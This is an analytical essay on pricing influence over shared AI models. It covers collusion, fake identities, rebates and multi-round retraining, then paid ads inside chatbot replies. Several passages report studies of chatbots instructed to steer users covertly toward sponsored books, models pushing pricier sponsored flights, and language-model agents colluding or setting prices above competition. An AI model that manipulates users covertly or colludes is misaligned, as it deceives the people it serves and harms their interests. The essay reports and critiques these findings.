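VCG payments are known to be vulnerable to collusion by losing bidders. In *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, Ausubel and Milgrom describe a sale of two radio licences in which one bidder will pay \$2 billion, but only for the pair. Two others each want one licence, which they value at \$0.5 billion. If these two each bid \$2 billion, they both win and pay nothing. This fails if the first bidder would pay \$1 billion for either licence separately, because each of the others would then owe \$1 billion. More generally, Ausubel and Milgrom prove that losing bidders can't profit from colluding if every bidder treats the goods as substitutes. Parties to a shared model rarely have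 this protection. For example, two hospitals that want plain replies don't compete for them, and each one's report makes the other's more effective.

One remedy is to charge the winners as a group. *Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods* (2017) accepts that no auction can resist collusion by every set of bidders, and focuses on collusion among bidders who would lose if they bid honestly. In the example, the provider could require the supporters of A to pay at least 10 in total, because the other group would have paid that much for B. The colluders would then lose 4 in total.

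But reporting honestly is no longer each party's best strategy. Suppose the two groups value A at 6 each, and the provider splits the charge of 10 equally but never charges a group more than it reported. A group that honestly reports 6 pays 5, but if it reports 4.5, A still wins and it pays only 4.5.

A provider could use group charges only where it suspects collusion. *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information* (Kudva, Dowling and Aswani, 2025) takes a similar approach to auctions of identical items, where colluders bid too little instead of too much. Software predicts which bidders are colluding, and the auctioneer sets one price using only the other bidders' bids. The presumed honest bidders buy first, and the suspects can buy what is left at the same price. If the predictions are right, even the colluders can't gain by lying. Wrongly accusing an honest bidder does more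 damage than missing a colluder. Wrong accusations would also do harm under group charges for a shared model, because two honest groups that value A at 6 each would pay 10 together instead of 8 if the provider suspected them of colluding.

*Breaking the Secret* (2026) tests a way to break up collusion from within. Language-model agents put down a deposit as a guarantee of honesty and can earn a reward for reporting collusion. Without the deposit, the agents colluded every time. A deposit of 3,000 to 4,000 of the experiment's money units was needed to bring collusion close to zero in all three models tested. Larger colluding groups were less stable because their members had more reason to betray them.

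Rewarding informers helps only if there is an agreement to report on. Novikov cites studies in which language models that set prices charged more than competition would allow, although nobody had told them to collude. The models learned to do this without needing to communicate. Parties that let software prepare their reports could end up colluding in the same way.

### Fake identities

A single party can produce the same result by registering twice. If one group that values A at 6 takes the place of the two small groups and reports 11 under each of two names, A wins and the group pays nothing.

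This differs from inflating a group's size, which the proof by Sun and colleagues covers. If the group registers once and reports 22, A wins but the group pays 10, a net loss of 4. Sun and colleagues assume that each party registers only once.

Under the KL penalty, a party can save money by registering under a second name, even if it otherwise reports truthfully. The table shows what the children's hospital gets from different registrations in the three-reply example, where its true scores are $(1,\ 0.6,\ 0.2)$, $\lambda$ is 1 and the cancer centre is honest.

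| Registration | True average score | Total charge | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One name, true size | 0.600 | 0.053 | 0.547 |
| One name, double size | 0.704 | 0.208 | 0.496 |
| Two names, half size each | 0.600 | 0.027 | 0.573 |
| Two names, half size each, both reporting (1, 0.6, 0) | 0.626 | 0.041 | 0.585 |
| Two names, full size each | 0.704 | 0.103 | 0.601 |

Splitting helps because the charge rises roughly with the square of the influence. For a small shift in the model, it is about

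$$p_i\approx\frac{w_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi}(r_i)}{2\lambda},$$

where the variance measures how much the party's scores differ across the model's replies. A name with half the weight pays about a quarter as much, so two such names pay about half as much in total. Ten names with a tenth of the weight each would pay about 0.005 in all. With enough names, influence is almost free, and the incentive to exaggerate returns.

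Checking staff numbers stops only some of this. Two real hospitals of half the size could agree to report $(1,\ 0.6,\ 0)$ and gain the same amount as in the table. The bill also depends on how an organisation is divided. If those two hospitals merged, the model would stay the same, but their charges under honest reporting would double.

*Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* proves that a bidder can't gain by using false names in a VCG auction if each extra item is worth less to the other bidders, taken together, the more items they already have. As with collusion, this result doesn't help when a bidder uses several names to support the same shared outcome.

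Auctions that resist false names in every case can be very inefficient. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) cites a result that, under reasonable conditions, any such auction for packages of $m$ items achieves at most $2/(m+1)$ of the best total value in the worst case, which is a fifth for nine items. More specialised designs may do better. *Sybil-Proofness of Generalized Adaptive Clinching and Implications for Blockchain Mechanism Design* (2026) presents a human-designed auction for blockchain trading, with an AI-generated proof that a form of truthfulness holds even when participants use false names.

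Software agents make it easy to create extra identities. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) describes a knowledge base maintained by AI agents, where every newcomer starts with a small weight and has to earn more. An attacker with thousands of agents can still outweigh established members, so the protocol also needs limits on how fast agents can join or act. Low starting weights would be a poor defence for a shared model, because splitting influence among many small identities reduces the total payment.

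A provider might instead look for registrations with suspiciously similar reports. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) tested a related idea in more than 20,000 calls to a language-model agent. A system that treated reports as independent became far too confident when many of them drew on the same evidence. A filter for duplicate reports reacted strongly to how the reports expressed their content but barely to whether they shared a source. A filter for reward models could flag two honest hospitals that want the same thing, and miss one hospital that varies the scores it submits under different names.

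A provider is therefore safer verifying the parties' identities than checking their reports. Verifying identities is feasible for licensed hospitals or the departments of a firm, but much harder for anonymous raters.

### Money that cannot go back to the parties

In the three-reply example, the two honest hospitals pay 0.053 each for a model that doesn't change. Returning the money can make lying profitable, even though it seems fair.

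Suppose the provider returns half of the total payments to each hospital. If both are honest, each gets back what it paid and ends up with 0.600. If the children's hospital claims twice its size, it pays 0.208 and the cancer centre pays 0.046. Each then gets back 0.127, which leaves the children's hospital with 0.623. It no longer pays in full for the harm it does, because its own charge increases its rebate.

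A safe rebate can't depend on the recipient's own report. For example, the provider could give each hospital half of what the other would have paid if it were the only party. Either hospital alone would pay 0.051 for moving the model away from the reference, so each would get 0.026. This would return about half of the money to the hospitals without changing their incentives.

In general, a provider can't return all the money it collects. Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, showed that the Groves family, which includes VCG, contains every mechanism that makes honesty a dominant strategy and always picks an efficient outcome. *Redistribution Mechanisms for Assignment of Heterogeneous Objects* (2014) explains that their later theorem rules out payments that also always sum to zero. Designers therefore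 look for rebates that return as large a share as possible in the worst case. *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains* (2016) finds the theorem less restrictive when there are many participants, but this helps little when the only participants are two hospitals.

*An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) calls payments "burned" if no outsider receives the remainder. A provider can keep the money instead, but it then gains from recruiting parties that disagree. In the example, two hospitals with opposite tastes pay 0.105 in total. Ten hospitals that all have the children's hospital's scores would pay only 0.017 in total, because removing any one of them barely changes the model.

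The same comparison shows that the charges need not match the cost of training. Sun and colleagues describe their payment as a way to allocate that cost, but the formula measures harm to the other parties and contains no term for computing costs. The provider would have to cover any shortfall with a separate fee that doesn't depend on the reports, such as one based on verified staff numbers.

### Reading scores as prices

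The provider can subtract a charge from a score only if both are in the same units. But under Sun and colleagues' scoring limits, a hospital's favourite reply can score 1 whether it is worth \$10 or \$10,000 to the hospital.

Suppose each point of average score is really worth $v$ dollars to each member of a party, but the provider converts charges at $c$ dollars per point. With $w$ members, the party wants to maximize

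$$v\,w\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-c\,p.$$

Dividing by $c$ turns this into the problem of an ordinary party with $wv/c$ members, so the party's best report is a size of $wv/c$ with its true scores. A hospital that values points at twice the provider's rate therefore does best by claiming twice as many staff as it has. In the three-reply example, this raises the children's hospital's net benefit, measured in the provider's units, from 1.147 to 1.200. If the provider checks staff numbers, the hospital can exaggerate its scores instead. Reporting $(1,\ 0.6,\ 0)$ gives it a net benefit of 1.169.

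The truthfulness result therefore requires a point to be worth the same number of dollars to every member of every party. If the provider averages scores across questions, a point must also be worth the same on every question, so a point on a question about side effects would have to be worth as much as one on a question about parking.

Comparisons between replies can't supply the missing prices. In the usual statistical model, which Kleine Buening and colleagues also use, a rater prefers reply $x$ to reply $y$ with probability

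$$\frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)}+e^{r(y)}}.$$

Adding 5 to every score changes nothing because only the differences between scores matter. A difference of 0.8 means the rater picks the higher-scored reply 69% of the time. The difference measures how consistently the rater chooses, not how much the rater would pay.

A provider can ask about money directly. For example, it could offer a hospital a choice between a plain reply and a detailed one with a discount, and find the discount at which the hospital switches. It could then drop the limits on scores and let parties report dollar values. The externality proof still holds for such reports, but parties that can pay more have more influence.

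### Parties that cannot afford their charge

Quasi-linear utility also assumes that a party can pay any charge up to the value of its benefit. A hospital may highly value better answers for patients but earn no income from those answers.

Ausubel and Milgrom show how a budget can leave a bidder with no dominant strategy. In another sale of two licences, bidder A values one at \$1 billion and both at \$2 billion, and can't bid more than \$1.2 billion. Bidder B offers \$800 million for one. Bidder C will offer either nothing or \$1.1 billion for one, and A doesn't know which.

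If C offers nothing, A should try to win both licences, which requires bidding less than \$400 million for a single one. If C offers \$1.1 billion, A should try to win one licence, which requires bidding more than \$800 million for it. No bid works in both cases. A can afford either outcome, since it would pay only \$800 million each time, but its budget limits what it can bid.

A clinic with a small budget would face the same problem in buying influence over a model, since it would have to guess the other parties' reports to know how much it could afford. Capping its bill would not solve this, because a party could then gain by exaggerating. If the provider never charged the children's hospital more than 0.1, for example, the hospital could double its claimed size and end up with 0.604 instead of 0.547. Paying in instalments helps a party that will earn the money later, but not one whose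 benefit never brings in money.

### Retraining every quarter

Hao and Duan object that payment schemes assume one round of feedback. In the three-reply example, a second round can reward lying if each quarter's model becomes the next quarter's reference model.

If both hospitals are honest for two quarters, the children's hospital gets a net benefit of 0.547 each quarter, or 1.095 in total. If it instead claims twice its size in the first quarter and is honest in the second, its first-quarter net benefit falls to 0.496, but the model now gives plain replies 47% of the time. The second quarter starts from that model, and the two hospitals' honest reports cancel out, so the model doesn't change. In that quarter the children's hospital gets an average score of 0.704 and pays 0.051, for a net benefit of 0.653. Its total is 1.149, more than it gets by being honest in both quarters.

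The provider can remove this incentive by always returning to the original reference model, but other incentives remain. A hospital that shows how much it is willing to pay this year may face a higher fixed fee next year. Novikov describes a similar problem, the ratchet effect, in Soviet enterprises, where planners based new targets on past output.

*The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) gives the best-known partial answer. In every period, each participant pays for the harm it causes the others, both now and later. Over time, its net benefit equals what its presence adds to everyone's total benefit, with future benefits discounted. In the example, the first-quarter lie also reduces the best that the provider could do for the cancer centre alone in the second quarter, after subtracting the KL penalty, from 0.653 to 0.547. Adding this loss of 0.105 to the children's hospital's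 bill would more than cancel the hospital's gain of 0.054.

Under this mechanism, honesty is best and participation stays worthwhile after any history, but the provider has to choose each model with all future quarters in mind and predict how the parties' preferences will change. The parties' private information must also be independent, which it isn't if news about a drug changes what every hospital wants. The guarantee is also weaker than a dominant strategy, since it says that honesty is best in every period if the others are honest too. *The uniqueness of dynamic Groves mechanisms on restricted domains* (2020) calls this "periodic ex-post".

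The payments may not balance either. *Dynamic mechanism design* (2021) applies the mechanism to repeated trade between one buyer and one seller, where the organiser loses the difference between their values on every trade. The paper proposes participation fees to cover the loss. Novikov notes that Athey and Segal found an efficient mechanism whose payments balance in every period, though it relies on a weaker form of truthfulness.

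Auctions for chatbot advertising have a similar gap. Yun and colleagues designed their auction for single replies and left conversations with several turns to future work. In those conversations, an advertiser could learn from one reply how to bid on the next.

### Who can be billed

Hao and Duan also object that payments involve "complicated billing issues", and Kleine Buening and colleagues call them "often impractical". The objection is strong for a pool of raters, who expect to be paid rather than charged. A rater who refused to pay could leave and open a new account.

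The objection is much weaker for the hospitals and departments that Sun and colleagues consider. They would share the cost of training anyway, so the provider has to bill each of them under any scheme. A single firm is the easiest case, because head office knows which departments exist and can keep any leftover money.

Even there, the person who sends the report may not feel the full cost of a charge. Suppose a manager loses any budget left unspent at the end of the year, and so treats a dollar of charges as a loss of only 50 cents. By the same arithmetic as before, the manager's best choice is to claim that the department is twice its actual size.

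## Whether influence over a shared model should be for sale

A provider that can identify and bill every party still has to decide whether to sell influence over the model. A strategyproof payment rule doesn't settle this, because it only makes parties report truthfully what they would pay.

### The case for charging

Prices show how much each party cares about a question, which ordinary votes do not. In the earlier painkiller example, the cancer centre could buy a warning that a majority vote would drop. Parties that care little about a question have no reason to pay, so they stop insisting on their preferred answer.

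Open prices may also replace worse ways of gaining influence. Someone has to decide how a shared model behaves, and parties that can't openly pay to influence that decision can still lobby the provider or threaten to leave. Large customers can do both more effectively. A published payment rule applies to everyone, and each party's bill shows how much influence it had.

The money can also pay for access. Feizi, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Online Advertisements with LLMs*, point out that advertising already lets people use search engines and many other services for free. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), ads in ChatGPT reached an annual revenue rate of \$1 billion less than 200 days after their launch and helped fund a free version. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users at the time, so this was less than a dollar per user per year. That can't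 have paid for much of each person's use, though the ads were still new.

OpenAI earns this money from ads below the replies, so the argument from free access supports selling advertising space. It supports selling influence over the reply itself only if separate ads can't raise enough to fund free access.

### When the higher bid comes from the smaller loss

Suppose a free clinic and a private hospital share an assistant and disagree about how much detail it should give. Detailed replies would confuse many of the clinic's patients, who would lose 300 hours a year on wasted trips. With plain replies, the hospital's patients would spend an extra 100 hours a year on phone calls. Both bid honestly, but the clinic can afford to bid only \$5 for each hour it saves its patients, while the hospital can afford \$40.

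| | Hours its patients lose if the other side wins | What it can pay per hour saved | Honest bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free clinic | 300 | \$5 | \$1,500 |
| Private hospital | 100 | \$40 | \$4,000 |

The hospital wins and pays \$1,500, the dollar value of the clinic's loss. The rule has worked as designed, but patients lose 300 hours instead of 100.

An economist might answer that both organisations would prefer a deal in which the hospital paid the clinic \$2,000 to accept detailed replies over plain replies for free. This is a good answer if the clinic gets the money, but under an externality payment the provider keeps it. If the provider compensated the clinic for whatever loss it reported, the clinic would have a reason to exaggerate. Even if the clinic received the \$2,000, it might not spend it on the patients who made the wasted trips.

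The provider could instead count each of the clinic's dollars as eight, which gives every patient's hour the same value. The clinic's bid then counts as \$12,000, so it wins and pays \$500, an eighth of the hospital's loss. But to choose that weight, the provider has to judge how much patients' time matters at each place, and prices were supposed to make that judgement unnecessary. The hospital could also get around the rule by paying the clinic to bid on its behalf.

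### Why some things stay off the market

Inequality is one of several reasons people give for keeping things off the market. In *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010), the philosopher Debra Satz names four warning signs: people who know too little about what they are agreeing to, people desperate enough to accept almost any terms, serious harm to individuals, and harm to society that undermines people's ability to deal with each other as equals. Auctions over a chatbot's replies raise the first concern, because users may not know that an auction took place.

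The philosopher Michael Sandel separates two objections to selling certain things in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012). One is about fairness, and it would disappear if everyone had the same amount of money. The other is about corruption, meaning that buying some things makes them worth less. One of his examples is a wedding speech bought online, which means less to the couple once they learn where it came from. Advice seems similar. A recommendation is useful largely because the adviser thinks it is good, and a payment gives the adviser another reason for making it.

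Elizabeth Anderson's *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) adds that markets respond to what people want regardless of their reasons. One hospital might want to drop a warning because it frightens patients needlessly, and another because it reduces demand for a profitable treatment. If they bid the same amount, a payment rule treats them alike. In a public discussion, the second hospital would have to find a reason others could accept.

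Almost every country bans the sale of kidneys, even between willing adults. In *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (2007), the economist Alvin Roth argues that designers should treat people's objections to a sale as real limits on what they can build. He helped to design kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. These exchanges achieve some of the gains of a market without anyone paying for a kidney. Hospitals that share a model could also trade concessions without payment, with one giving way on the length of replies and the other on how much the replies say about side effects.

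### Equal budgets instead of money

Barter works only when two parties each want what the other can give up. Equal budgets of artificial currency let many parties make such trades at once without giving richer parties more influence.

One way to spend the currency is quadratic voting, which Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl analysed in the 2010s. A party can cast several votes on the same question, but $v$ votes cost $v^2$ credits:

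| Votes on one question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost in credits | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 100 |
| Cost of the last vote | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 19 |

The rising cost of each extra vote encourages parties to spread their votes according to how much they care. Suppose a hospital has 100 credits for two questions and cares a third more about the first than the second. If a vote is equally likely to be decisive on either question, the hospital does best to cast 8 votes on the first and 6 on the second, which cost 64 and 36 credits. If every vote cost one credit, it would put all 100 on the first question, whether that question mattered a third more or ten times as much.

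Suppose the ten hospitals from the painkiller example have 100 credits each, and vote on the warning and on whether the assistant should book appointments. The cancer centre cares only about the warning and casts 10 votes for it. Each of the other nine cares ten times as much about bookings as about the warning, so it casts about one vote against the warning and spends the rest of its credits on bookings. The warning wins by 10 votes to 9.

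If nobody cared about bookings, the nine hospitals would have nothing else to spend their credits on. Each would cast 10 votes against the warning and they would defeat it by 90 to 10, although they cared about it no more than before. Credits show how much a question matters to a party compared with its other concerns, but not how much it matters compared with other parties' concerns.

Credits also weaken the proof of truthfulness. The proof for externality payments subtracts the payment from the party's benefit, which makes sense only if paying is a real loss. Suppose a provider runs a second-price auction in credits that expire at midnight. A hospital with 100 credits left should bid all of them, even if winning hardly matters, because it can't use them for anything else. Earlier in the year, its best bid would depend on what the credits might buy later, which would depend on how the other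 hospitals were going to bid.

Quadratic voting requires similar guesswork. If the hospital that cast 8 and 6 votes learned that the first question was already decided, it should cast 10 votes on the second. Quadratic voting with real money isn't strategyproof either, but Lalley and Weyl proved that, under certain assumptions, its result approaches the efficient one as the number of voters grows. Real money gives wealthier parties an advantage again, though a weaker one, because a party that spends 100 times as much gets only ten times as many votes.

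Linking many decisions can restore some of the lost honesty. Suppose each hospital may mark only 10 of 100 questions as vital. A hospital that marks a trivial question has one fewer mark for a question it cares about. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein proved in 2007 that rules of this kind come close to the efficient result when there are many similar but unrelated decisions. But the designer has to know in advance how often parties will feel strongly.

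Feeding America, a network of food banks in the United States, has used an artificial currency since 2005. Food banks use the currency to bid for truckloads of donated food, and those that serve more people in need receive more of it. They can also save it, so a food bank with plenty of potatoes can wait for cereal. A provider could give hospitals credits in proportion to their verified patient numbers and let them save credits from year to year.

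Equal budgets address Sandel's fairness objection but not his corruption objection. A hospital can still get a warning removed because it wants this enough to spend its credits, and the patients who lose the warning have no credits.

### Sharing the bill within an organisation

Most of these objections are weak when the parties are departments of one firm. Head office sets their budgets, so a department with a larger budget usually has it because the firm wants it to do more. Charging departments for influence over a shared model is then much like charging them for office space. If the model also answers the public, the firm should keep legally required statements out of the bidding.

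Separate hospitals are a harder case, because their budgets reflect how rich their patients or donors are, and patients bear the results. Charging for influence over the length and tone of replies may be acceptable, since a bad outcome there is usually an annoyance. But whether the model warns about a dangerous drug interaction shouldn't depend on what a cancer centre can afford. The provider can set such warnings as constraints in advance and charge only for influence over the model's other behaviour.

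### Ads beside the answer

Ads outside the reply sell users' attention but not influence over what the model says. OpenAI shows them only to adults on ChatGPT's free plan and its low-cost Go plan, and free users can turn them off in exchange for fewer daily messages. The company labels each ad and keeps ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics. It chooses ads based on the current conversation and, if the user's settings allow, past chats. It gives advertisers only totals, such as views and clicks. By October 2026, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

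Anthropic refuses to show ads, even separate, labelled ones. Its *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads can explore causes such as stress or habits, while one that depends on ads has a reason to look for something to sell. Ads in a separate box would still reward the company for prolonging conversations, when the most helpful reply might be a short one. Anthropic also argues that advertising tends to expand once revenue targets depend on it. It accepts that other companies may reasonably choose differently, and says it would explain any change to its own policy. Anthropic earns its revenue from businesses and subscribers, so it has less to lose by refusing ads than a company with a billion users and a large free service.

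ChatGPT's advertising has expanded, as one would expect from Anthropic's argument, but so far only outside the answers. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced picture ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image, and the company plans to explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but it did not describe those measures.

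PPC Land's *ChatGPT opens ads to 700M users* (2026) reported in January that Microsoft and Google were already earning billions from AI-powered ad placements. *LLM Ads Explained* (2026), a marketing guide, says that Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode and Microsoft's Copilot carry ads, and that the AI search company Perplexity has stopped running them.

### Ads inside the answer

Most of the auctions for replies would put advertising into the text itself. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) describes an April 2025 survey of 48 people in which more than a third of the comments raised concerns about trust and objectivity, including the fear that ads would influence users without their noticing. Experiments suggest this fear is reasonable.

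In the largest study, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose one book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. The software randomly designated a fifth of the books on display as sponsored. Some participants used a search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5.

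| How the service promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without users noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

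Accuracy here is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no promotion score zero. A book chosen at random would be sponsored 20% of the time. Replacing the search page with a chatbot therefore made little difference until the chatbot was told to persuade.

The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% with labels was not statistically significant, but labels may still have an effect. Salvi and colleagues recruited enough people to detect a difference of about ten points, so they could have missed a smaller one. They also ran the labelled version two weeks after the unlabelled one, with new participants.

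It is less clear that the persuasion harmed anyone. Participants could exchange their book for \$1, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the versions. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the three versions with persuasion, and hardly at all with the search page. An advocate of advertising could fairly say that most people stood by their choices, but the catalogue came from lists of readers' favourite books, so being steered to a random one did them little harm.

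Other purchases of influence can cost users more. In one study, most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when their operator nudged them to. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the test on twelve models and tried four requests that a user could add to the question. The most effective request reduced sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. This defence is short and simple, but users have to suspect that they need it.

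An older experiment suggests that users may prefer hidden advertising until they find out about it. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 179 people use a chatbot with no ads, with unlabelled ads in its replies, or with the same kind of ads and a "Sponsored" link. About half of those who had the link didn't notice it. Participants rated replies with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than replies without ads, but called the practice manipulative once they knew about it. Each version had only about 60 users, and the models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are now old.

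### Disclosure rules and what labels miss

Consumer protection law already restricts much hidden paid influence. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Its 2015 policy statement on ads that resemble other content treats an ad as deceptive if its format misleads reasonable consumers about its commercial nature, even if every claim in it is true. The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans paid promotion in editorial content unless the payment is made clear, and a 2019 amendment bans undisclosed paid placement in search results. A chatbot that recommended a hotel because the hotel had paid, without disclosing the payment, would probably break these rules.

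The EU's Digital Services Act goes further and requires online platforms to show who paid for each ad and why the user is seeing it. It is less clear whether this applies to a chatbot's replies, because the act defines platforms as services that publish what users supply.

A label works best when the ad is a separate piece of text. A token auction may not produce one, so the platform could label only the whole reply. A label on a product also doesn't show how the chatbot treats the alternatives. In the book experiment, participants were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats about the other books or described them flatly. These are correlations, since the researchers didn't control which tactics the chatbot used, but they suggest that much of the advertising was in unlabeled text.

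Telling users what the chatbot is trying to do may work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) studied 1,500 people who discussed policy issues with a chatbot. Beforehand, some saw a label saying it was an AI, some saw a notice that it intended to persuade them, and the rest saw neither. The notice reduced persuasion, and 79% of those who saw it remembered it. The AI label added little information, because 98% of the people who saw no label also knew they had been talking to a chatbot. These results don't necessarily conflict with the one on "Sponsored" labels, because disclosure may affect policy opinions and book choices differently.

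The position of an ad also matters. An ad at the start of a reply is easy to notice but delays the answer. *LLMAdBench* has people compare different positions, with and without a label, while keeping the question, answer and ad the same. This should help separate the two effects.

### Whether closeness to the reference model protects users

Users don't bid in these auctions. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* represents their interests by how close the replies stay to the reference model's. This gives users some protection, because a good reference model rarely gives bad advice and the penalty discourages large departures from it.

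However, the penalty measures how unusual a reply is, not how much harm it does. In the earlier example, an airline raised its share of replies about Hawaii from 1% to 6.9% by giving a score of 2 to replies that named it. The penalty would be the same whether the airline charged the usual \$300 for the trip or \$600, although a user who followed the advice would pay \$300 more at the higher fare.

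If the airline charged \$600, a better reference model might name it in only 0.1% of replies. The airline could still reach 6.9% by scoring those replies 4.3 instead of 2, and it may well be able to afford that with a fare twice as high.

The penalty may also favour ads that are hard to notice. If an advertiser likes two replies equally, the formula gives more probability to the one the reference model is more likely to write. An ad that reads like an ordinary answer therefore incurs a smaller penalty than an obvious one. In the book experiment, the chatbot that hid what it was promoting persuaded fewer people, but participants identified far fewer of the books it promoted.

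Some designs account for users' interests more explicitly. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* adds the value of ad-free content to the objective, but the platform chooses that value and the tests still measure quality by similarity to a reply without ads. Feizi and colleagues propose that the platform predict how satisfied users will be with each version of a reply and use this prediction when choosing the winner. However, in the experiments, people who talked to the persuasive chatbot were more satisfied than people who used the search page, and Tang and colleagues found higher ratings for replies with hidden ads. A platform that maximized satisfaction might therefore choose advertising that users would object to if they knew about it.

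A platform could instead tell a random sample of users which options were sponsored, ask whether they would choose the same again, and exclude advertisers whose customers often change their minds. This would make users' interests a constraint that advertisers couldn't override by bidding more. It would still miss harms that users can't recognise, such as the chatbot never mentioning a better product.

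### The values of a public model

The case against prices is strongest when a model with hundreds of millions of users answers questions about politics, history or religion. Suppose a government offered to pay for a favourable account of a border dispute. Under an externality payment rule, it would be charged for the loss to everyone else, measured by what they would pay to prevent it. If the people on the other side of the border were poor, the charge would be low.

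Most democracies ban the sale of votes for a similar reason. The voter and the buyer may both gain, but the result binds everyone else, and elections are supposed to give citizens equal standing regardless of wealth. Giving stakeholders equal credits would respect that principle better than letting them pay for influence. But a majority with few other concerns could still spend its credits on making the model disparage a minority, so credits are better suited to choosing between acceptable policies than to settling questions about anyone's basic rights.

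Someone who favours prices can reply that banning them doesn't make people equal. If nobody can buy influence over a public model's values, its developer still chooses those values, and most users still have no say. Equal standing would require a procedure that gives users a say, such as the strategyproof votes and lotteries described earlier, though these usually give up some of the achievable benefit.
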